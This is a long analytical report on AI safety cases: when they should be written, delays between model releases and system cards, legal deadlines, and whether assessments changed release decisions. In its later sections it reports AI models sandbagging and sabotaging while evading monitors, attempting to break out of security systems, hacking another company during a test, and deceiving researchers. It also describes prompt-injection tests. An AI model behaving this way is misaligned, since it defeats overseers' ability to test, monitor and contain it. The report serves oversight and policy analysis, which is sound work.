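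Buhl and colleagues cover early decisions better. They also take deployment as their main example, but they say that safety cases could inform a decision to begin a training run. They recommend that, during design and training, a developer sketch the argument it intends to make, use the sketch to choose safeguards such as data filtering, look for gaps, and keep records that might serve as evidence. The aim is to build safety into the design so that it isn't "tagged on at the end". Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief.

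Buhl and colleagues' example is closer to what their critics describe. Its argument is that the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The scope mentions that the model was trained on a large public collection of web text, but none of the five kinds of evidence concerns how the developer chose or filtered that text. A company that copied the example and skipped the advice would produce a safety case only after the system was built.

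Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) wrote *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper does discuss steps during development and how far current training methods encourage deception. It also proposes splitting safety cases into parts, including a "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this separates decisions that affect one another.

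That objection is weaker than the rest. Somebody has to approve the first training run before the later stages exist, and the approver needs a document about that run. Established safety engineering also divides its cases by phase. British defence, for example, uses preliminary, interim and operational versions. Dividing a case does harm only if the parts become inconsistent, for example if the data team assumes that a later filter will catch what it leaves in, while the filter team assumes that the data is clean.

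Feakins and colleagues have a better complaint about organisational culture. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that these arguments matter more for powerful models, because the less people understand such a model, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it.

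Other work from the same circle is less tied to deployment than the critique suggests. AISI was already describing safety cases for a "training or deployment context" in August 2024. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing money from a bank. If the developer has maintained a safety case throughout development, the engineers can consult it before they decide. These papers allow for safety cases before deployment, but they say much less about what would count as good evidence at those earlier stages.

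### Abilities that nobody can specify in advance

The best argument for writing a safety case late is that an AI company doesn't know what its system can do until it has built it. Lee and colleagues contrast language models with aircraft control systems. Engineers design a control system to a specification, it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and they can trace a hazard to a component. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and its abilities are "discovered after training". Some weaknesses, such as a tendency to drop its safeguards when a user asks it to play a role, show up only in tests that resemble real use.

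The critics Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) concede in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose AI can be too complex for established assurance methods, which engineers built for particular contexts.

How far the defence reaches depends on the claim. Here are some that Heron's safety case might include.

| Claim about Heron | Earliest useful evidence | Does it need the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
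| The attack code in the training data covers only flaws that software makers have already fixed | A check of the data before training | No |
| Outsiders can reach the model only through the filter | An attempted break-in with an older model on the same servers | No, unless the servers change |
| Staff can withdraw the model within an hour | A rehearsal with an older model | No |
| The filter stops requests for attacks | Tests with an older model | Yes, for the final result |
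| Leaving out some of the attack code makes Heron less dangerous | A comparison of small models | Yes, to confirm that the effect carries over |
| Heron can't find a serious flaw that its makers have not anticipated | Weak forecasts from earlier models | Yes |
| Heron behaves as well in use as it does in tests | Experiments on the training process | Yes, and tests of the finished model may not settle it |

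The company can settle the claims about data, servers and staff before it trains anything, so the unpredictability of Heron's abilities doesn't justify leaving them until later. It is a good reason for delay only with the claims about the filter and the attack code. Early evidence on those can guide a decision, but someone has to repeat the work on the finished model.

Uncertainty about a model's capabilities explains late evidence better than it explains a late argument. A company that can't predict whether Heron will find serious new flaws can still decide in January how it will test for them and what it will do if Heron finds them. Uncertainty is also a reason to keep cheap options open. If nobody knows how capable the model will be, it makes sense to train it on servers secure enough for a dangerous one, because moving it after it turns out to be dangerous may be too late.

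The last row raises a further problem with relying on late tests. Buhl and colleagues warn that future systems may change their behaviour strategically to pass evaluations. If so, passing results from the finished model would become weaker evidence of safety just as models became more dangerous, and safety cases would have to rely more on evidence about a model's internal workings and its training. A developer that kept no training records and ran no experiments during development would find that evidence hard to recreate.

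The scheming paper's argument from earlier models depends on the assumption that a training feature that looks harmless in a weak model is also less likely to cause scheming in a strong one. That may be false, since a weak model might fail to scheme only because it isn't capable enough. The argument is most useful where researchers can vary one feature at a time and see scheming appear in at least some experiments, because its absence in the others is then less likely to be due to a lack of ability.

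### Cases that change as the evidence arrives

If some evidence has to come late, the safety case's writers can start with the claims they expect to make and revise the case as results come in. Buhl and colleagues want these revisions to continue after release. If the case includes a claim about how often a model refuses harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual rate in use. A newly discovered way around the safeguards, or a marked improvement in the model's abilities, should prompt a revision.

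Lee and colleagues propose a system that would automate much of the work on a safety case. A builder would use the results of design-stage risk assessments to set out the claims and the evidence each one needs. Test results and monitoring data would later be added to the same document. A government body or accredited outsider would use a validator to check that the case is complete and the evidence genuine, and a registry would store the approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed.

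Connecting a safety case to live measurements would help with shelf-ware, since the case would be hard to forget. But the paper proposes regenerating both claims and evidence as the system evolves, which creates a new danger. If a filter starts to miss 4% of attacks and the claim changes from "misses fewer than 1%" to "misses fewer than 5%", the updated case is accurate but no longer constrains anyone. New evidence should update the result automatically, but a person with the authority to stop the release should have to approve any change to the claim.

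Writing every safety case from scratch takes time and invites omissions, and reusable templates help with both. A template supplies the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and the developer fills it in for a particular model. Lee and colleagues offer patterns for four situations common in AI: abilities that only testing reveals, comparisons with no reliable right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold. They apply the framework to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

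Developers can use a template before the model exists to spot missing evidence early. If the section for evidence about training data is empty a month before training, someone can still fill it. But companies that share a template also share its omissions, and a template written around tests of the finished model will lead every user towards writing the safety case late. The pattern for comparisons needs particular care because it lets a developer argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, and as Lee and colleagues note, the older system may never have been certified as safe.

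Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York take a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). They propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument about the whole system, meaning the model together with the people, equipment and procedures around it. They intend it for both narrow tools and products built on frontier models. It draws on three earlier York methods, PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS (University of York, *Understanding the BIG Argument for AI safety cases*, 2025). AMLAS is the most relevant to early decisions, because developers who use it justify their choice of data and their training process as well as reporting test results.

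The whole-system approach works best where the setting is known. A team that builds an assistant for one hospital can ask which doctors will use it, what they will do when it is wrong and which records it can read. The company that trained the underlying model had to choose its architecture and data, which are the hardest choices to reverse, before it knew about the hospital or thousands of other uses. It can assume a range of settings and design for the most dangerous one it is willing to allow, but then somebody has to enforce that limit at release.

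### The objection that the science is missing

Starting a safety case early won't help if nobody knows how to make the argument. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, November 2026) raises this objection. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, accepts that safety cases should be maintained throughout a system's life, but doubts whether the methods work for highly capable AI.

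Engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary between the system, which the designer controls, and its environment. They miss risks they are responsible for if they draw it too tightly, and have to answer for things they can't influence if they draw it too widely. They then specify the system's operating conditions and usually concentrate on harm from its intended use, leaving deliberate attacks aside. Long argues that applying these steps to advanced AI raises the same unsolved scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, the basic theory of systems that pursue goals.

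An AI agent that writes its own tools, delegates work to other agents and stores notes for later use has no obvious boundary. A list of operating conditions is of limited use if the agent can change those conditions. A method that excludes deliberate attacks is a poor fit for a system that might be working against its operators.

AISI, which supports safety cases, also acknowledged in a February 2025 post that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases are not yet possible. The post's open questions include how to word the top claim and how to measure confidence in an argument. AISI's researchers see this gap as a reason to publish sketches now, so that others can find the faults.

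*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent trained through a debate game, which is meant to reward honesty even on questions that people can't easily judge for themselves. The case makes four claims: the agent has become good at the game, being good at the game means that it is mostly honest, it will stay about as honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors. A developer can measure whether the agent plays well and choose a setting where mistakes do little damage, but can't settle in the same way whether skill at the game implies honesty. The paper lists research that would have to succeed before the whole argument became convincing.

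Long's objection is therefore strongest against claims about what a model is trying to do, and much weaker against the early claims in Heron's table. A company can check a dataset, rehearse a shutdown or test whether a filter changes what a small model knows without a theory of goals. But those claims aren't enough to support the top claim if the model is capable enough to evade its safeguards. A company that sketched its argument before training would see that no known method could support one of the necessary claims, and could still choose a less capable model or a more restricted use.

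## Checking the dates of safety documents against release

A safety document was late for the public if its first version appeared after the day people outside the company could first use the model. The lag is the number of days between those two dates. Both dates are easy to get wrong because companies release models in stages, rename them, and rewrite documents without changing the web address.

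### When people could first use the model

Deep research, an OpenAI tool that spends up to half an hour searching the web before it writes a report, reached customers in stages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), subscribers to the Pro plan got it on 2 February 2025, except in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where it arrived on 5 February. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got it on 25 February, and OpenAI published the system card the same day. The system card therefore came out 23, 20 or 0 days after release, depending on which group's access counts as the release.

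Google's labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro raise a similar question. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced the model on 25 March as "experimental", and Google later called it a preview. But people could already use it for their own work, and Google was advertising it as its most intelligent model.

The most useful rule is to date a release from when outsiders can first use the model for their own purposes, whatever the company calls that access. Under this rule, a limited preview counts as a release, but access for people the company has asked to test the model does not. Some cases fall in between. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model on real tasks and sent feedback before its release in April 2026. If those partners were also getting useful work done, the first use came before the public release.

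Release dates can also differ by region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and for Britain the figure was 7%. Even within one region, the date can differ by product. The web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, but European developers could build on the model from the start.

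### Which version of the document appeared first

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April 2025, 22 days after the model's release. Google later replaced it with a newer version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, and explained in a footnote that the model previously called "Preview" is now "Experimental (03-25)", and that "Preview" now means a version from 6 May. A reader who missed the footnote could match the April card to the May model and conclude that Google had published the card almost three weeks before the model's release.

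The contents changed as well. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describe a six-page card without key safety results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. By July, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, examined the card, it had 17 pages, eight of them on the most serious risks. The lag of 22 days therefore applies only to the short version, and people waited longer to learn how the model could help someone make a weapon.

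OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) may also have changed without notice. The copy on the company's website is dated 25 February 2025, and its text describes a policy with four categories of risk, including persuasion. But one of its tables lists thresholds for AI self-improvement instead of persuasion. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its policy in April 2025, so someone probably added the table after the date on the page.

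OpenAI has since become better at recording revisions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with a log of changes made on 9, 22 and 29 September. In these revisions, the company explained more fully how its alignment tests related to the model's training, removed a confusing chart and corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. A reader can use such a log to work out roughly what the public knew on launch day, but needs a saved copy of the original to recover the exact wording.

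Some outsiders save copies of safety documents. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, compared the versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card from 2 and 5 September 2026. It found a reference removed and a link replaced, and judged that the edit didn't change the safety assessment. It also stores a digital fingerprint of each version so others can confirm that nobody has altered the copy.

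### What counts as a separate model

Companies also decide which products share a document. In September and October 2026, OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, then in a separate update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). It covered GPT-6.1 Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Someone who searched only for "GPT-6.1 Terra System Card" might wrongly report it missing. OpenAI's index page, *Deployment safety*, helps a little, but it lists the recent documents without dates, so a reader has to open each one to find its date.

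Google sometimes spreads a model's safety argument across several documents. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) found the argument for Gemini 3 Pro divided among a short model card, a longer report under Google's frontier safety framework and a supplement on methods. In such cases, a reader should record when each document appeared, because the short card may be on time while the report with the reasoning is late.

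An appendix or a shared card can be adequate as long as the company tested each product and reports the differences, so that readers don't have to assume that results for one product apply to another.

### Releases and lags in 2025 and 2026

The table counts from the first access anywhere, including previews, to the first version of a system card or model card.

| Release | Company | First outside access | First card | Lag in days |
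|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
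| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No separate card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026, selected organisations | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 0 |
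| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 26 June 2026, selected partners | 26 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

Ten of the fifteen entries had a card on the day of release. This share is not an estimate of how often the industry publishes cards on time, since several releases are in the table because people complained about them. Eleven of the entries are also from OpenAI, partly because it prints a publication date on each card.

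Several of the documents listed as published on the release date were for models released in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied a preview for a small group of partners, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got that model first and paying subscribers got it over the following days, so most subscribers could have read the card before they used the model. OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to developers a day after release and, according to its *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), updated the card that day to describe the extra safeguards for them. For GPT-6.2, the release date in Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) matches the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

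Two broader surveys cover related questions, but neither gives an industry-wide average for the lag between a model's release and its card. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the content of seven companies' documents. It found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3, about five months after that model's release. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published a 22-page technical report on its R1 model that contained nothing on safety evaluations. GovAI studied how late models reached a market, not how late their safety documents were. Calculating an industry-wide average would require listing every release in advance and applying the same rules about previews and variants to all of them.

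### What the companies said, and how to check it

On 2 April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). OpenAI gave a similar explanation for deep research. One day after the launch, it added a note to its announcement saying that it had tested the underlying model and rated it "Medium", the second-lowest of its four risk levels. It promised to publish a system card when Plus subscribers got access, and did so.

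Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, considered whether Google had delayed because it hadn't finished its tests, or because it had finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release. Kahn and Nolan report that he found the lack of detail in the April card worrying too. An outsider can't tell from the publication date whether Google had finished its tests. An auditor could, given dated test results, a digital fingerprint of the version tested and the date when the people who approved the release received the results. If the fingerprint matched the released model and the dates came before 25 March, the records would support Google's account. Google could show them to an auditor without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

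OpenAI's system card for deep research gives part of this evidence. OpenAI distinguishes the version it launched from a research-only version that lacked the extra safety training, and says it ran a final round of evaluations before launch. But it also did more testing in the weeks before Plus subscribers got access. The result tables don't give test dates, so a reader can't tell which results the company had at launch on 2 February.

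Google's "preview" label is easier to assess, because anyone can look up who had access. In April 2025, people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro with some limits through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. Preview status could justify a shorter safety document if only a few known testers had the model, but it is a weak reason when students all over the country can use the model and ask it dangerous questions.

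OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level that would block release. The relevant comparison is therefore with GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 did no better than GPT-4o on tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI could reasonably rely on the older evaluation. If it did better, o3's greater strength would be little reassurance, because customers would still have access to GPT-4.1's added abilities. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing a page of results from the same tests on both models.

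OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Pro and Thinking are here!* shows that the two models were released together. But the card published that day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), names only Thinking in its title and introduction. OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also leaves out Pro, naming only the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.2.

OpenAI explains its reasoning most clearly in the GPT-5.5 card. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses more parallel computation, so OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. If the same explanation applies to GPT-5.4 Pro, its missing card looks much less alarming than a newly trained model's would.

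The extra computing could still matter for the hardest tasks. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and a parallel setting makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a successful one. The parallel setting would then succeed 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, of the time, so a company with a 30% threshold would reach different conclusions about the two settings. The gain would usually be smaller in practice, because real attempts are less independent and models make mistakes when choosing among them. In August 2025, OpenAI measured the biological abilities of GPT-5's Pro setting separately because the ordinary model was already close to a threshold.

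Outsiders can check GPT-5.4 Pro by running the same tests on it and the ordinary model, concentrating on those where the ordinary model came close to a limit. This is expensive because Pro costs twelve times as much as the ordinary model for the same amount of text, according to a price list that a user posted under OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could spare outsiders this work by stating in each card which tests it repeated on Pro and why it skipped the others.

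### Deadlines in pledges and laws

Google, OpenAI and other companies had made several promises before the delays of 2025. At the White House in July 2023, they pledged to publish reports on the safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial test results of major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In October 2023, Google also committed to follow a G7 code that calls for public reporting. The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced further commitments, and governments have since added rules with dates and penalties.

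| Rule | What must exist, and when | Who sees it | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and public information on how the company applies it; no deadline for each model | The public; governments may get more detail | Information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm | None |
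| EU code of practice, 2025 | A safety and security report on each model that poses systemic risk, by the time it goes on the EU market | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Up to 15 working days' grace for a company acting in good faith that sends an interim report at once | The code is voluntary; under the AI Act, fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
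| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A transparency report before or at the same time as the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Redactions for trade secrets and security; access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model is not a release | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As amended, much the same as in California | The public | Similar redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
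| US executive order, June 2026 | Early access to the model itself, up to 30 days before release; no public document | The federal government | Participation is voluntary | None in the order |

Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It has a case on a literal reading, since neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline. But a report on a new model is meant to inform people while the model is new, and a pledge that a company could satisfy at any time would have little value. The Seoul exception for sensitive information doesn't explain the delay, because Google could have withheld the sensitive results and published the rest in March. The signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments. Nolan and Kahn report that Google did not answer when they asked whether it had submitted the model to the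 British or American government institutes for testing.

The California law deals with most of these excuses. A company can meet it with a system card, but has to publish the card by release, and a preview open to ordinary users counts as a release. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so OpenAI could not escape the requirement by saying that it sells a better model. However, outsiders rarely know how much computing a company used, so they may be unable to tell whether the law covers a model. A company can also still argue that a pro setting, which runs the same model for longer, does not substantially modify it.

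All three late cards in the table date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and every card listed for 2026 was on time. The law may have contributed, but we can't tell from the table, because most of the 2026 entries are from OpenAI, which had already published its cards for o3 and ChatGPT agent on time when it wasn't required to.

European deadlines are harder for outsiders to check, because the report goes to the AI Office. A company could send a full report on time and publish its system card a month later, or do the reverse. The code's grace period of fifteen working days is also close to the lags that caused the complaints in 2025. Counted from Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, it would have ended on 15 April, the day before Google published the card. For deep research, it would have ended on 21 February if counted from the American launch, four days before the card came out, or on 26 February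 if counted from access in the European Economic Area, a day after the card. The code did not exist yet, and a public card is not the report it requires, but the comparison shows that the choice of starting date can determine whether a document is late. According to GovAI, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025 and became enforceable only in August 2026.

The American executive order differs from the others because it gives officials the model instead of a document. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, yet that month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government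 its plans and the models' abilities before the launch on 26 June, and limited the preview to trusted partners at the government's request. Officials had therefore seen evidence before the public card appeared, and acted on it or on something else they knew. A public card released on time reveals very little about such an exchange.

### How much to infer from a lag

The harm from a late card depends partly on who can use the model in the meantime. Deep research went without a card for 23 days, while only Pro subscribers had access. Gemini 2.5 Pro went without one for 22 days, but far more people could use it. A missing card also matters more if the model has dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, although the public may need the card to find out whether it does.

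A safety document published late can still describe work that improved the model. OpenAI tested whether malicious web pages could manipulate deep research. One kind of attack using images made the version without the extra safety training answer with a random location in 18.5% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the version OpenAI launched. These figures are rough because they come from only 27 and 38 samples, respectively, but the other four kinds of attack in the same set never succeeded against the launched version. OpenAI says it added the new protections before launch. If so, the tests were early enough to lead to better training, even though the system card was published late.

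A card can also be published promptly and contain very little. Meta had published its Llama 4 card by 9 April 2025, within days of the model's release. The Future of Life Institute found that the card mentioned tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks but gave no numerical results. A ranking based only on lag would place it far above the deep research card, which has more than a dozen tables.

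When a company publishes a card on launch day, as with versions A and C of Heron's safety case, outsiders can't tell whether it finished the card before deciding to release the model. The public knows slightly more about the timing for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to release the model soon and would publish the details of its tests in a system card at launch. The post was online by 2 September, when ConductAtlas saved a copy of the GPT-5 card that links to it. OpenAI therefore announced its plan at least a day before the public could read the Astra card. Its managers may already have had a full draft by then, and they could still have changed their minds about the release.

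## Testing whether a document changed a decision

OpenAI revised its plans for GPT-6 Astra several times in the summer of 2026. A reader who wants to know whether a safety assessment was behind such changes can put four questions to any release:

1. Did the company record the standard before it had the result?
2. Could the result have failed the standard?
3. Did a plan change?
4. Did the safety assessment cause the change, or did an incident, an order or a commercial reason?

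### What the questions ask

A standard has to link a result to a consequence. For example, Heron's makers might write in March that they will postpone the launch if more than two of the thirty testers get an attack past the filter.

Even a recorded standard may be impossible to fail. The company could give testers too little time to find problems, such as one afternoon each, or it could promise only that Heron will be "sufficiently safe", a standard that counts as met unless someone in charge is willing to say otherwise.

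To tell whether a plan changed, a reader needs evidence of the earlier plan, such as a launch date promised to a customer. Narrower access, more training and new safeguards count as changes, but a filter the company already planned to add does not.

The hardest part is usually establishing whether the document caused the change. It helps to check how closely the change matches the assessment's findings. If Heron did badly in its tests and a sister model did well, a delay to Heron alone suggests that the test results were the cause, while a delay to both suggests another cause, such as a shortage of computing power.

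Four good answers are strong evidence that an assessment constrained a decision. One bad answer doesn't prove that it didn't, because a safe model would pass its tests and launch as planned. The questions also apply only when a document can be linked to a specific decision. Google DeepMind, for instance, has published a safety case arguing that its models were not capable enough to scheme, but its role in any release is unclear.

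| Decision | Standard recorded first? | Could the result have failed it? | Did a plan change? | Was the assessment the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, though Anthropic narrowed part of it eight days earlier | Yes | Safeguards, yes; launch date unknown | Very likely |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Probably not | No clear standard to fail | Probably | Probably |
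| OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and adds safeguards, August and September 2026 | Yes for the model's abilities, only loosely for the safeguards | Yes for the abilities | Yes | For some measures; an incident led to others |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently | Yes, and it did | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses training, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | No | No result to judge | Yes | No, an incident was |

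### Anthropic's two decisions

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. For models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic's scaling policy had already set out measures to block such help and better protect the model's weights against theft. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give this help, but announced that it could no longer rule this out and was adding the safeguards as a precaution.

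On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the extra safeguards because it judged that model to be below the threshold. This is the best public evidence about why Anthropic added the safeguards. An incident or a wish for good publicity would probably have affected both models, but Anthropic added them only to the model with the worrying results.

The standard was less firm than it looks, because on 14 May Anthropic amended its security requirements so that they no longer had to cover certain insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it settled the final wording when it already knew what it would have to meet. It is also unclear whether the launch date moved. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance, as a company with such a policy should, which would avoid a visible delay.

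The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview was a larger departure from normal practice. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on the adoption of AI, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible. Instead, it gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models. Anthropic appears to have made this decision after seeing the results, without a pass mark that required it. The public learned of the decision and the system card at the same time.

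Companies also restrict models for commercial reasons. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because the use of Astra had strained its computing capacity. Anthropic could have had a similar problem in April, but the danger it described was not a pretext. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. When Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, which fits the safety explanation better than a shortage of computing capacity.

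### Astra's Critical rating

Astra has the most detailed public record of the five, because OpenAI published four accounts of the model's risks in four weeks. OpenAI had set its standard well before then. Its Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and the April 2025 version commits OpenAI to having safeguards in place during development once a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of release plans. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

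OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had decided the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated one level lower, at High, so the assessment could give either answer. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed Astra's rating. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in some browsers. Astra did far better than Sol on this test too, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

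OpenAI then changed its plans. It paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at launch. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

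However, OpenAI had two reasons to slow down. Before it assessed Astra, other OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and the Astra assessment together as the reasons for slowing down. The details make it possible to separate some of the effects:

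- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In its September account, OpenAI linked this pause to the incident.
- It introduced closer monitoring of training and test runs in which models use tools. This applied to every model at least as capable as Sol, so it would have covered Astra whatever its rating.
- After the finding of 7 August, it extended the monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools. This extension is the clearest effect of the rating itself.

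The extension had a real price. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a model needs to do its work.

The framework is much vaguer about when safeguards are good enough. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time on very hard tasks, and Astra never did. These are big improvements, but a reader can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have stopped the release.

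OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports one unfavourable result, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI released the model anyway and promised to keep investigating. This may have been sensible, since Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But unless OpenAI had set a limit on how much harder monitoring could become, no monitoring result could have counted as a failure.

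Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Anyone who judges a later model by the framework will have to check which version was in force when the results came in.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to an earlier Wall Street Journal report, summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but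 in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

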